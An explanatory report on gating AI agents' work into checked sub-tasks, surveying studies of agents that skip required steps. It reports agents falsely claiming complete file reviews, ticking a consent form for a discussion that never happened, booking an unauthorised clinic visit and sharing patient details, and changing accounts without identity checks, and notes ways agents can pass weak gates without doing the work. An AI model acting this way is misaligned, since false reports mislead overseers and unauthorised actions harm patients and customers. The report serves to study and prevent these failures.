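# Splitting Work into Gated Sub-tasks to Stop AI Agents Skipping Steps: How It Works and Where It Fails

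## Why do AI agents skip steps they were told to take?

In sequential sub-task gating, a person or program divides a long job into smaller pieces, and an AI agent may begin a piece only after the previous one has passed a check. Developers use this method because an agent given the whole job at once will often skip required steps and then hand in the result as finished. How much gating can help depends on why agents skip steps, and there are several competing explanations for this, none of them settled.

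An agent here is a language model working in a loop. The model reads a task, calls a tool (such as a command that opens a file or sends a message), reads the result and chooses the next call, until it stops or something outside stops it. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the prompts, the tools and any memory, and holds the rules for continuing and stopping. Everything the model takes into account at a given moment must fit in its context window, a limited amount of text that holds the instructions, the conversation so far and the tool results. Developers measure the window in tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. A long job can fill the window, and the harness then has to drop something or replace older text with a summary. A sub-task is one piece of a divided job, with its own end point.

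### A missing step, a false claim and bad work

Suppose a company asks an agent to read forty files before a software release and report any problems. If the agent opens only thirty, it has skipped steps, meaning it did not take required actions, regardless of what its final report looks like. If it then writes that it reviewed all forty, it has also made a false completion claim, a statement that the record of its own tool calls contradicts. If it opens all forty but overlooks an obvious bug in one, it has done a step badly rather than skipped it.

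Skipping a step, hiding the skip and reaching a wrong conclusion are separate failures, but people confuse them because each can result in the same disappointing document. An agent checking whether a release is safe might skip ten files and admit it, or skip them without saying so and still correctly conclude that the release is safe, in which case nobody notices. An agent can also perform a step too late for it to be useful, such as asking for a patient's consent after sending out the patient's records.

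### How often agents skip steps

The most exact count of skipped steps comes from patient advocacy, the administrative work of getting a patient the care that a clinician has recommended. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) turned 47 real, de-identified cases into simulated worlds, each with insurers, clinics, suppliers and a patient whom the agent can call or write to. A typical world has seven parties, 31 facts and eight operations that change something, such as an order for a walker. A language model translates the agent's sentences into operations, but deterministic code decides what happens. When the agent attempts an operation, the code checks whether the agent already has the permission it needs, whether it has confirmed the facts it relies on, and whether the world's rules forbid the action. A run counts as a "strict pass" only if it reaches every required outcome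 and breaks none of these rules.

Fourteen frontier models attempted each world three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. Of these, 921 reached every required outcome, but only 667 also kept every procedural rule. The other 254, or 28% of the apparent successes, broke at least one rule. In 164 of them the agent lacked a permission it needed, in 126 it acted or wrote without evidence, and in 88 it took a prohibited action (a run can fall into more than one group). An agent that fails to get a required consent, or sends an order before anyone has confirmed the facts behind it, has clearly skipped a step. Some of the other violations are not strictly skipped steps, such as when an agent makes up a fact and enters it on a form.

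In one case, a patient on Ohio Medicaid wanted a mobility scooter. Claude Opus 5 asked for and received the patient's consent to contact the primary care office. It then ticked a box on the consent form certifying that the patient had reviewed when the authority ends and how to revoke it, though it had never raised the subject. Later it booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic that the patient had not authorised, and passed on the patient's date of birth and member number. All sixteen runs that reached every required outcome in this world put the same false authorisation on the form.

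A model that is good at completing a job isn't necessarily good at following the procedure. Opus 5 reached all the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, more than any other model, but 36% of those completed runs broke a rule. GPT-5.6 Terra completed far fewer runs, and 14% of them broke a rule. The share of completed runs that broke a rule rose with difficulty, from 11% in the light worlds to 24% in the standard ones and 45% in the hard ones. The confidence intervals are wide because there were 47 worlds, all from a single advocacy platform, and Vasudevan and colleagues decline to rank the top models. Still, the gap between outcomes and procedure appears across all the models.

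BABA-Bench counts breaches of procedure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure. It checks whether an agent opened the files its user had asked it to review, then compares that with what the agent wrote afterwards. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five review jobs: a sprint-planning brief, a collection of mathematical proofs, a security audit, an infrastructure review and a release check. An agent can finish every job if it keeps going, because nothing is broken or missing. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, for 1,140 runs in total.

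Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, even though a file counted as opened if just one line unique to it appeared anywhere in the tool results. The prompts asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review, which gave it a natural place to mention the gap. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. Agents admitted the gap in only about one in five incomplete runs.

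Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, against 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Some of the misses in the second group were due to ordinary poor work, but most misses overall happened because the agent had not read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the lines needed to recognise them had appeared in context, and 1.8% otherwise. The 67.9% figure should not be applied to everyday use, because Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to demand thoroughness and refined most of the scenarios by trying them on Claude Opus. Simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

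A third body of evidence comes from *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on everyday Java programming tasks drawn from interviews with programmers and anonymised usage records. Each agent works through sixteen scenarios twice, once with a neutral simulated user and once with a rude one, for a total of 32 sessions. Many of the tasks prescribe numbered steps with pauses for the user's approval. A language model then reviews each session, judging whether the agent followed those instructions separately from whether the result was good. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at least 15 of the 32 reviews reported skipped or merged steps, edits before approval, or a failure to stop at a required checkpoint. In one session, the agent went straight from step 2 to step 8.

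The figure covers only one model, which had a middling-to-weak average of 52 out of 100 for instruction compliance, compared with 75 for the best setup. It also combines several kinds of breach. Podivilov and colleagues have published no study of how well their automated judge agrees with human readers. The figure is still useful for describing the forms that skipping takes when the instructions spell out a sequence.

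### Why a score for the outcome misses it

Most tests of agents look at the end state, for example by running the project's tests or comparing a database with the correct one. These tests can detect a skipped step only if skipping it changed the end state, and many of the most important steps can be skipped without changing it. A clinic appointment looks the same in the calendar whether or not the patient agreed to it. The end state is also the same if an agent skips a check that would have found nothing wrong.

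*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) showed the same problem earlier, in models that are now outdated. It introduced AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompt and has a language model check the record of the run against them. The paper applied AgentPex to τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs that scores agents mainly by the final state of a database. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score, 48 broke at least one procedural rule.

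That 83% sounds worse than it is, because by far the most common breach was one of protocol. The model wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. Some of the other breaches were real omissions. In 11 instances the model did arithmetic in its head where its instructions required a calculator tool. In one of these, it told the customer that $248 and $259 make $507, which is correct, so the outcome score did not reflect the skipped step. The tool that found these breaches also found seven instances of o4-mini changing customers' accounts without first verifying who the customer was. Such a run could have a good outcome only if the customer happened to be the right person.

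One example in that work also shows that it can be unclear whether a step was required. A customer asks for help with flights she has booked twice, and the agent cancels the two duplicates but never looks up the bookings again to confirm. Sharma and colleagues list this as a skipped verification. But the requirement came from a plan that AgentPex itself had generated for the task, so arguably nobody had told the agent to do it. BABA-Bench's requirements are less open to dispute because expert advocates reviewed each case and the rules are written in code.

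Outcome scores also distort comparisons between systems. In the AgentLens results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code passed the most objective checks, at 90.6%, but scored only 62 for following instructions. Opus 4.7 in the researchers' own harness passed 81.2% and scored 75. A developer who picks an agent by its pass rate may be picking one that follows instructions less closely.

### Do instructions lose their force?

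Three explanations for skipping are common: instructions lose influence in a long context, models finish early as the context fills, and training rewarded work that looked finished. The BABA-Bench results suggest a fourth, that the agent never worked out which steps the case needed. Most of the relevant experiments measure something closely related to skipping rather than skipping itself, so they provide only indirect evidence.

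According to the fading explanation, an instruction at the start of the context has less influence on the model's next choice as thousands of lines of tool output accumulate after it. In the extreme case, the harness removes the early text, including the instruction. On this view, agents skip steps for roughly the same reason a person forgets an item at the top of a long list.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested how well several models followed standing rules over 25 turns of conversation. Some rules required an action and others prohibited one. A Mistral Large model's compliance with one "do not" rule fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25, and Qwen 3.5's compliance with a similar rule fell from 60% to 10%. Compliance with the "do" rules mostly held steady. Mistral's stayed at or near 100% throughout, and Nemotron's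 improved over the conversation. Gemma 4 followed nearly all the rules of both kinds.

Fading does not easily explain skipped steps, because skipping a step appears to break a "do" rule, the kind that persisted. But fading could still be the cause, since procedural steps often come with a prohibition, such as "do not edit before the user approves" or "do not share records without consent". An agent that loses track of the prohibition will skip the step it protected. The checkpoints missed in AgentLens and the consents missed in BABA-Bench both fit this pattern. However, nobody has run the turn-by-turn test on rules that combine a required step with a prohibition, and models differ too much for a single curve to describe all agents.

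The number of instructions may explain more skipped steps than fading does. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses "laziness" for answers that address only some parts of a request, notes that the chance of satisfying every instruction falls roughly exponentially as instructions are added. If a model follows each instruction with probability *p*, independently of the others, it follows all *n* of them with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% each, it follows all of ten instructions 60% of the time and all of thirty 21% of the time. A model with a small, constant rate of omission will therefore skip something on nearly every long job, even if no instruction fades.

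An experiment on long sequences of decisions also linked declining success to the number of dependent steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the number of steps from 2 to 32 and, separately, the amount of text in the context, using the natural history, a compressed history, or a history with extra padding. If a crowded context caused the decline, padding should have made it steeper and compression should have made it shallower. With the natural history, each doubling in the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. Padding lowered success overall but left that rate statistically unchanged. Compression made the decline steeper, at about 0.50 per doubling. The experiment measured task success, though, so a failed run could mean that the agent did a step badly rather than skipped it.

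How much a model has to do at once also matters. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) had models trace a finite-state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for moving from one to the next. Models could keep going when each prompt contained one action, but their performance collapsed when a prompt contained two in sequence. Letting models write out their reasoning recovered much of the lost performance, because they could note the state they had reached after the first action. Agents that reason at length between tool calls already have this benefit, so the collapse is less relevant to current agents than to older ones.

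Two features of the main benchmarks suggest that forgetting is not the only reason agents skip steps. In OverclaimBench, every collection of files fitted in every model's context window, so no agent had to leave a file unread for lack of room. In BABA-Bench, the harness rebuilds a case file after every action and puts it into the agent's prompt, with the facts found so far and any guidance document the agent has opened. Agents opened the document explaining when to obtain consent in 76% of runs, and it then stayed in the prompt. Within each model, 29% of the runs that had opened it still committed a permission breach, compared with 39% of those that had not. Vasudevan and colleagues point out that this comparison is observational. Still, some agents broke the rule while it was in their prompt, which looks more like a failure to apply the rule than a failure to remember it.

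### Do models wind up as the context fills?

Some models start wrapping up when they estimate that their context window is nearly full, whether or not the work is done. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety" in an engineering post on long-running agents. The tendency was so strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that summarising the earlier conversation did not fix it, and the engineers had to start a fresh agent with an empty window and a written handover. They found the tendency largely gone in Opus 4.5, but in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that Opus 4.5 would often declare itself finished just before it ran out of context.

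*Lost in Context* (2026) hypothesizes that models give up because they misjudge how many tokens a problem will take. Its experiment compared the models' estimates with the number of tokens they used. Models that expressed worry about the context overestimated their needs by about 24%, while models that simply attempted the problem underestimated them by 19%. The difference is statistically solid, but it doesn't establish that misjudgment causes models to give up, because a problem that looks hard could independently raise the estimate and lead the model to give up.

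Models can also start saving context long before it runs short. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) let models decide when to compact, that is, to replace earlier text with a summary. A one-sentence instruction to consider this only at 85% of the budget kept most of them close to that mark. Without the instruction, Kimi's typical first compaction moved from 84% of a 128,000-token budget to 29%, and Opus, which had hardly ever compacted with the instruction, did so at 16%. Compacting early is not the same as skipping a step, but it can lose details of an instruction, and it shows models acting as though space were scarce when most of it is free.

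The BABA-Bench results fit a loose version of this account, since agents did stop early, but they count against a strict one. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent called the tool that closes the case while required work was still open, and only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. The prompt showed agents how many actions remained. Gemini 3.7 Flash used 46 actions on average, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the limit. The approaching limit therefore doesn't explain why an agent closes a case with a hundred actions left. Rule breaches weren't concentrated at the end of runs either. In completed runs with a permission breach, the first breach came at a median of 42% of the way through, and in 35% of these runs it came in the first third.

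### Did training reward the look of finished work?

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees only a final report, or reads the full record carelessly, an agent that skips a step and reports success scores as high as one that does the work. An agent that admits skipping the step may even score lower. Over many tasks, the model learns to produce work that looks complete.

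Smyth and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. In specification gaming, the grader cannot tell a convincing summary from executed work, and the model learns to satisfy the grader. Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the grader can tell the difference. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did what it reported, training never distinguished finishing the work from reporting that it was finished. A model that had learned the second goal would have behaved perfectly until it met a job long or tedious enough to make the difference matter. The way graders assign credit may also be a cause. Training often gives an entire run a single score, so a skipped step in a successful run gets reinforced along with everything else.

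OverclaimBench acknowledges that it did not test any of this, and its evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI has attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. In OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs, and they misled the reader in 93.6%, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning what they had skipped. Within each developer's family, the more capable models were about as likely as the less capable ones to present a partial review as complete. Greenblatt, whose report OverclaimBench cites as an inspiration, guesses at the same cause after noticing that agents tended to skip the parts that were harder to do and harder to check.

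This explanation accounts for false claims better than for skipped steps. It explains why an agent with ten unread files would write "all files reviewed", but it explains why the files went unread only if training also pushes agents to save effort or stop early. The BABA-Bench results don't fit that. Completed runs that broke a rule were longer than valid ones, at 80 steps compared with 56. When Vasudevan and colleagues compared runs by the same model in the same world, the rule-breaking run took six more steps on average and was the shorter of the two in only a third of 75 pairs. These agents were wandering rather than saving effort, and along the way they did something they had no permission to do.

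The false claims also appear in BABA-Bench, where 233 of the 717 closing summaries that clearly claimed completion came from runs that had not reached all the outcomes. Here the models did differ, as such claims were true 88% of the time for Claude Opus 5 and 30% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of that gap exists because a model that usually finishes will usually be right when it says it has finished, but a false claim still misleads the person or program reading the summary.

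### Or did the agent never find the route?

The largest effect in any of these studies came from giving the agent a correct procedure to follow. Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route, a sequence of actions known to reach every outcome without breaking a rule. The share of strict passes rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. Both models could carry out a correct procedure nearly every time, but usually could not work one out from a brief, a few contacts and some general guidance.

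Other details support this reading. An agent that misses a permission in a given world tends to miss it again. In 68% of the model-and-world pairs with a permission breach, the breach recurred in at least two of the three attempts. In seven hard worlds, agents reached all the outcomes 52 times but never earned a strict pass, and in each of those worlds almost every agent missed the same one permission. If agents were forgetting steps at random, the misses would be scattered, but they cluster on steps whose necessity is hard to see, like the separate consent for the wheelchair clinic. Reducing reasoning also hurt procedure more than outcomes. With Muse Spark's reasoning at its minimum, outcome completion dropped 8.5 points and the strict-pass rate dropped 27 points.

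The experiment tested only two models. It also doesn't show whether agents had failed to find the route or had forgotten it, because a verified route doubles as a clear, ordered reminder and would help in both cases. Nor does the result apply to OverclaimBench, where the route was trivial to find because the user asked for a review of files that were already there. Failure to find the route looks like the best of the four explanations for skipped steps in open-ended casework, but it explains almost none of the skipping in tedious work with an obvious procedure.

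### What each explanation predicts

If instructions have less effect as a job goes on, smaller sub-tasks should help even without checks between them, because each can start with a short prompt containing only the rules it needs. The gain should be greatest for prohibitions and for rules that apply late in the job.

If agents skip steps only because each instruction has some chance of being missed, however, splitting the work does not help by itself. An agent that follows each instruction 95% of the time has a 21% chance of following all thirty, whether they come together or in ten sub-tasks of three. But splitting lets the agent fix mistakes along the way. Suppose a perfect check follows each sub-task and the agent gets one more attempt at any that fails. Each sub-task then passes about 98% of the time, and the agent completes the whole job correctly about 81% of the time. On these assumptions,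 all of the improvement comes from the check, and splitting only reduces how much work a second attempt has to repeat. The results on compressed histories also suggest that an agent starting a sub-task with too thin a summary of earlier work could do worse than one working in a crowded context.

If a long context makes models wrap up early, starting each sub-task with a fresh context should prevent it. The benefit should appear in the last steps of a job, and only in models that tend to wrap up early. Anthropic's experience with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 fits that prediction.

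If training rewarded agents for appearing to finish, dividing the work should not solve the problem. An agent with that habit will make each sub-task look finished, and a gate that relies on the agent's own report will accept them all. Skipping should fall only where faking a pass is harder than doing the step. One experiment comes close to testing division by itself. In 1,200 further runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six Claude and GPT models to delegate substantial parts of the review to subagents (further instances of the same model) or forbade it. Requiring delegation raised the share of runs that touched every file in both families, though not significantly for GPT-5.6 Terra. Yet 50.3% of the reviews that remained incomplete still claimed to be complete, and between 83% and 100% of them, depending on the model, failed to disclose the gap. In the Claude family, that share rose.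 The reviews that stay incomplete even with subagents may be the harder ones, so the increase does not prove that delegation makes reports less honest. But division reduced skipping without visibly improving the reporting, as one would expect if the two problems have different causes.

If the agent cannot find the route, whether gated sub-tasks help depends on who writes them. A list from someone who knows the procedure should help about as much as the verified routes did. An agent that writes its own list will probably leave out the consent step it would have missed anyway, and it can then pass every gate without asking for consent.

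## How does sequential sub-task gating work?

Sequential gating combines two older techniques. The model plans before it works, and ordinary code checks its output before the next step begins. Plan-and-Solve prompting (2023), an early form of the first technique, replaced the usual "Let's think step by step" with an instruction to devise a plan and then carry it out. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the planning of LLM agents*, credit it with gains in mathematical, common-sense and symbolic reasoning. But Plan-and-Solve changed only the prompt, so nothing outside the model checked whether it had followed its plan.

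Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang describe the checking half in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024). In "prompt chaining", each model call works on the output of the previous one. They suggest placing a programmatic check, which their diagram labels a "gate", between calls. In one example, a model writes an outline, a check confirms that it meets certain criteria, and only then does a model write the document. They recommend the pattern for jobs that divide cleanly into fixed sub-tasks. It trades speed for accuracy by making each call easier.

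Schluntz and Zhang call a system a workflow if code fixes its path and an agent if the model directs its own process. Sequential gating falls between the two, because code fixes the order of the sub-tasks but an agent works freely inside each one.

### Planning in advance or along the way

The list of sub-tasks can be written before the work starts or during it. Decomposition-first methods, as Huang, Liu and colleagues call them, produce the whole list before the first action. Interleaved methods produce only one or two sub-tasks at a time and choose the next based on what has happened so far. An ordinary agent loop is interleaved in this sense, even though it has no list.

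A list written in advance keeps each sub-task tied to the original job, which reduces the risk that the model forgets part of the job. But if one step goes wrong, or the list itself was wrong, the whole job can fail unless something can revise the plan. Interleaved planning copes better with surprises, but over a long run the model can drift from what the user wanted.

Listing the sub-tasks in advance also lets a person write the checks before the agent starts, so the agent does not write the checks for its own work. If the agent adds sub-tasks as it goes, it or another model must also write a gate for each new one. Huang, Liu and colleagues also warn that a plan with dozens of sub-tasks can exceed what the model can keep track of in its context. A program that holds the list outside the model avoids that problem.

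Mixed arrangements are common. A model can write the list once, at the start, and later sessions can treat it as fixed.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose a company wants an agent to review 40 expense claims, numbered C01 to C40. The agent must extract the details of each claim, check them against company policy, write to employees whose receipts are missing, and report to the finance manager. The finance department already knows this procedure, so it can define the four stages in advance.

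Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *StateGate*, set out an algorithm for running a job of this kind. They designed it for finding security holes in software, but little in the algorithm is specific to security. It has three parts: an orchestrator, which is a program that runs the stages in order; a validator, which carries out the checks; and a state file, which records progress. Applied to the expense claims, it works like this:

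1. The developer prepares a list of stages. Each entry points to the instructions for that stage, the tools the agent may use during it and the check at its end. The developer also sets a maximum number of retries, *R*.
2. The orchestrator creates the state file, which records the current stage, the gates already passed and the number of retries used.
3. The orchestrator starts an agent with a short header shared by all stages and the instructions for the current stage only. During extraction, the agent's prompt contains nothing about policy or receipts.
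4. The orchestrator supplies only the tools on that stage's list. The extraction agent can open claims and write records, but it has no tool for sending email.
5. The agent works until it stops.
6. The validator runs the exit check on the files the agent has left behind.
7. If the check fails, the validator returns a list of what is missing, such as "no record for C12, C29 and C31". The orchestrator adds this list to the prompt and runs the stage again. It can do so *R* times, so *R* = 2 allows three runs in total.
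8. If the stage still fails after the last retry, the orchestrator stops the whole job and reports which gate failed.
9. If the check passes, the orchestrator moves to the next stage and saves the new state to disk at once. After a crash, it can resume from there without repeating the stages that have passed.

The agent can keep notes on its progress, but only the orchestrator can change the official record. Huang, Fu and colleagues call the notes the "claimed state" and the record the "authoritative state". If an agent writes "extraction complete" after 37 claims, the validator checks the note against the files, and the orchestrator's record still shows extraction as unfinished.

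Each run, including each retry, is a separate execution with a short prompt. This should help with two of the suspected causes of skipping, which are instructions losing their influence and models finishing early as their context fills. However, the next agent depends on what the earlier one saved. If the extraction agent detected that C08 and C19 seemed to describe the same dinner but had nowhere to record this, the agent checking policy will not have that information.

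Huang, Fu and colleagues say that withholding later instructions and tools "physically" cuts off the possibility of skipping. This does prevent jumping ahead, since an agent without a reporting tool can't deliver the final report during extraction. But the extraction agent can still leave out something within its own stage, such as C12, and only the exit check will catch the omission. The protection against jumping ahead also depends on the harness being able to remove a tool. The researchers acknowledge that if the harness can only tell the agent not to use email, the restriction is just another sentence in the prompt.

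Because of the hard stop, a gated agent that gives up after 37 claims produces no report, and a person has to find out why. Without the gates, the agent may produce a normal-looking report. In the one security audit that Huang, Fu and colleagues describe, the full design found a vulnerability that three simpler set-ups missed.

### Which rules can become checks?

Not every instruction can become a gate. StateGate uses four tests, and a rule that fails any of them stays in the prompt.

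- **Can code decide it?** "Flag any meal over $60 a head" has a definite answer, while "use good judgement about client entertainment" does not.
- **Does it leave evidence?** "Think about whether two claims cover the same dinner" happens inside the model and leaves no file to inspect. A developer can sometimes fix this by changing the rule to require a written list of suspected duplicates, though the list proves only that the agent wrote it.
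- **Does it apply across a stage boundary?** "Convert foreign currencies at the rate for the day of purchase" is an instruction for use within extraction. "Do not start the policy check until all claims have records" governs the move from one stage to the next, so it can be a gate.
- **Can the sentence be deleted without losing anything?** A rule that alcohol is not reimbursable because the company's auditors reject it also helps the agent interpret an ambiguous restaurant bill. Code may enforce the prohibition, but the agent still needs the explanation.

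When a rule passes all four tests, StateGate records when to check it, what evidence to use and which of four forms the check should take. A field check reads a value in a file, for example to see whether C12's record has an amount. A state check verifies that the job is in a permitted state, such as "extraction passed" before the policy stage begins. A count check compares the number of items with a threshold, such as 40 records. A permission check searches the tool log or the orchestrator's authorisations for anything the agent was not allowed to do.

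StateGate's own security task uses three of these checks at its main gates. A count check at the end of the first analysis confirms that the agent has saved enough files. A state check before a stage prevents it from starting out of order. A field check before the final verification tests for evidence from each step of the diagnosis.

Huang, Fu and colleagues claim that any hard rule that code can decide reduces to one of these four forms without loss. This seems too strong, unless other code does some of the work first. For example, "The total in the report equals the sum of the 40 amounts" compares several files, so a script would have to calculate the sum and save it for a field check to read. A count would also miss the error if the agent wrote C12 twice and omitted C13, because there would still be 40 records. To catch this, the check needs to compare the claim numbers with the original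 list.

A model also helps turn rules into gates, so the gates themselves may be wrong. StateGate checks for one kind of mistake, a gate that passes everything. Its generator deliberately damages a set of simulated files and confirms that the corresponding gate reports an error. For the expense claims, a developer could delete one record and blank out an amount in another. Without a test like this, a developer who sees every check pass can't tell whether the agent was careful or the gate is broken.

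### The four gates for the expense claims

Suppose the company's policy has six rules. The gates could be as follows:

| Stage | Tools available | What must be true before the agent moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Open claims, write records | There is exactly one record for each of C01 to C40. Each has a name, date, amount, category and a yes or no for "receipt attached". The tool log shows that the agent opened every claim. |
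| Check against policy | Read records and policy, write verdicts | Every claim has a verdict of "meets", "breaks" or "unclear" on each of the six rules, making 240 verdicts. Each verdict quotes the detail it relies on. |
| Request missing receipts | Look up employees, send email | For every record marked "no receipt", the mail server's log shows one message to the right employee with the claim number in it. |
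| Report | Read earlier files, write report, submit it | The report covers all 40 claims, its total matches the extracted amounts, and it lists every broken rule and every receipt still outstanding. The orchestrator releases it to the manager only after this check. |

The extraction gate catches unopened claims, missing records and blank fields. Without the tool log, an agent could invent a plausible record from a file name, and it would pass the gate. Even with the log, the gate can't detect that the agent didn't read the third page of a claim if the tool returned only the first. It also misses an amount of $48 copied as $84, but that is a copying error rather than a skipped step.

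The policy gate is the weakest of the four because comparing a claim with a rule leaves no trace except the verdict. The gate catches an agent that stops after C25, because 90 verdicts will be missing, and one that ignores the sixth rule throughout. But an agent could write "meets" 240 times without comparing anything. The required quotation makes this a little harder, since code can confirm that the quoted detail appears in the record, but an agent can copy a detail without thinking about it. If a rule involves only numbers, such as a limit on hotel prices, the developer can have code apply it, which leaves the agent no step to skip.

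The gate on receipt requests uses better evidence, because the mail server writes the log and the agent can't edit it. The gate catches both a request the agent never sent and a false claim to have sent one. But it relies on the first stage being correct. If the extraction agent recorded a photographed menu as C17's receipt, C17 is not on the list of missing receipts, and nobody will ask for the real one. The gate also runs after the emails have gone out, so it can detect a message to the wrong employee but can't recall it. It passes as soon as the agent has asked for the receipts, whether or not anyone has replied, so the report has to list the receipts still outstanding.

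The report gate catches claims that the agent dropped along the way and broken rules that it found but left out of the report. It cannot catch a broken rule that the agent missed in the second stage.

None of the four can catch a step that nobody wrote down. If the finance manager also expects the agent to check the claims against last month's for duplicates, but the procedure doesn't mention it, the agent can pass every gate without doing so. The unlisted consents in BABA-Bench pose the same difficulty.

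### Who judges, and on what evidence?

Gates differ in how hard they are to pass without doing the work. From weakest to strongest, they are usually the agent's own statement, a checklist, a reviewer, an artefact check and an action precondition. The order depends on who decides and who produces the evidence. It is only a rough guide, since a careless artefact check can be worse than a good reviewer.

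The weakest gate accepts the agent's own statement, such as "All 40 claims extracted." It would have passed every false claim in OverclaimBench that a review was complete. Developers can easily build such a gate by accident. Huang, Fu and colleagues note that workflow frameworks such as LangGraph control which stage may follow which, but leave it to the agent to report whether it has finished a stage. A diagram of such a system can look strictly gated even when every gate relies on the agent's report.

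In Nguyen and Tran's *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026), an agent may propose that a task is complete, but a verifier with read-only access decides whether to accept the proposal. Doubtful cases "fail closed", meaning that a task with weak evidence, a skipped check or an unclear owner counts as not done. The verifier cannot repair the work it is judging, so it can't fill in a missing step and then approve it.

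Nguyen and Tran's figures do not show how well this works. Of 1,800 verification events with a known outcome, 1,791 succeeded, but most of the data was synthetic and only 17 events came from production. They also say that this figure is not a task success rate. They ran a second checker alongside the first, without letting it block anything. Only 2 of its 518 predictions that a claim should be blocked were correct. If it had been able to block claims, it would have stopped a great deal of acceptable work, so they kept it advisory.

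A checklist is better than a general statement because the agent has to account for each item separately. If it skipped reading three claims, it would have to make three false entries to hide that, and a person can spot-check those entries. But the agent can still tick a box without doing what the box describes, as Claude Opus 5 did with the patient's consent form in BABA-Bench.

### Anthropic's feature list

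The best-known checklist for agents comes from Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, an engineering post from November 2025. It deals with software projects too long for a single context window, where each new session starts with no memory of the last. When told to build a copy of the claude.ai website, Claude Opus 4.5 tended to fail in two ways. Sometimes it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. At other times, a new session later in the project saw that much of the site existed and declared the job done.

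Anthropic's solution reserves the first session for setup. An "initializer" agent expands the user's request into a file of over 200 features, all marked as failing. One entry reads "New chat button creates a fresh conversation", followed by five steps for testing it and a "passes" field set to false. The initializer also writes a start-up script and a progress log, and makes the first entry in the project's version history.

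Each later session reads the log and the history, chooses a feature, builds it, tests it and leaves the code working for the next session. According to Seven Mental, a site of notes on the subject, the coding agent may change only the "passes" field and must not delete or edit the test descriptions. The engineers chose JSON, a structured data format, over formatted text because models were less likely to rewrite it incidentally. An agent with write access to the file can still change it.

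The list stops an agent from deciding that a half-built site is finished. The site now counts as finished when no entry is still marked false, which ordinary code can check. But an entry can be wrongly marked as passing, because the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes. According to a summary of the post, agents often marked features complete without checking that they worked from end to end, for instance after testing individual parts while the interface was broken. Anthropic therefore had the coding agent operate the site through a browser, as a user would, before marking a feature as passed.

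As in the expense example, the list can also be incomplete. The initializer, a model, writes the list, and any feature it omits never appears as failing. Anthropic's later design used three agents (a planner, a generator and an evaluator) so that the agent doing the work no longer judged it.

### Claude Code's completion evaluator

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers this separation as a built-in command. A user types `/goal` followed by a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean" (a lint step checks code for style and common errors). According to Anthropic's documentation, *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a small, fast evaluator model checks the condition after each turn. A turn can include many tool calls and ends when Claude would otherwise hand control back to the user. If the condition does not hold, Claude starts another turn. The goal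 clears when the evaluator judges the condition met or impossible to meet, or when an error occurs that the user has to fix.

The evaluator, Claude Haiku by default, is a reviewer as this report uses the term, meaning a second model instance that judges the work. It decides from the transcript, which contains Claude's own statements and tool output. Daily Dose of DS's *Claude Code's /goal Command* points out that the condition about tests works because the test results appear in the conversation. "The app is production-ready" doesn't work as a condition, because no command produces output that proves it.

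If the condition for the expense claims were "all 40 claims have been extracted", the evaluator might trust whatever Claude had written. A better condition is "`check_records.py` reports 40 complete records", as long as Claude runs the script and does not alter it. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic recommends conditions like this, with one measurable end state, a stated way of proving it and any constraints that matter, such as "no other test file is modified". The evaluator then needs to do little more than read the output of an artefact check.

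By itself, `/goal` provides only one gate, at the end of a job. A user could set a separate goal for each of the four stages in turn, but the command would not hide the later instructions or remove the email tool. Users can limit the number of attempts, as *R* does in StateGate. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* gives "stop after 5 tries" as an example. Claude Code also has stop hooks. Clawdbytes' *Keep Claude working toward a goal* (2026) notes that these let the user's own script or prompt decide instead of the built-in evaluator. If the user chooses a script, a model no longer makes the final decision.

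OpenAI offers a similar command for its coding agent, Codex. Its guidance also asks for one stopping condition and for commands or artefacts that prove progress. But VentureBeat reports that OpenAI lets the working model decide when it has finished unless the user adds an evaluator, and that LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit support separate evaluation but require developers to build it. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that separating the builder from the judge is sound design but works best when the end state is verifiable. For work that needs design judgement, he would rather have a human decide.

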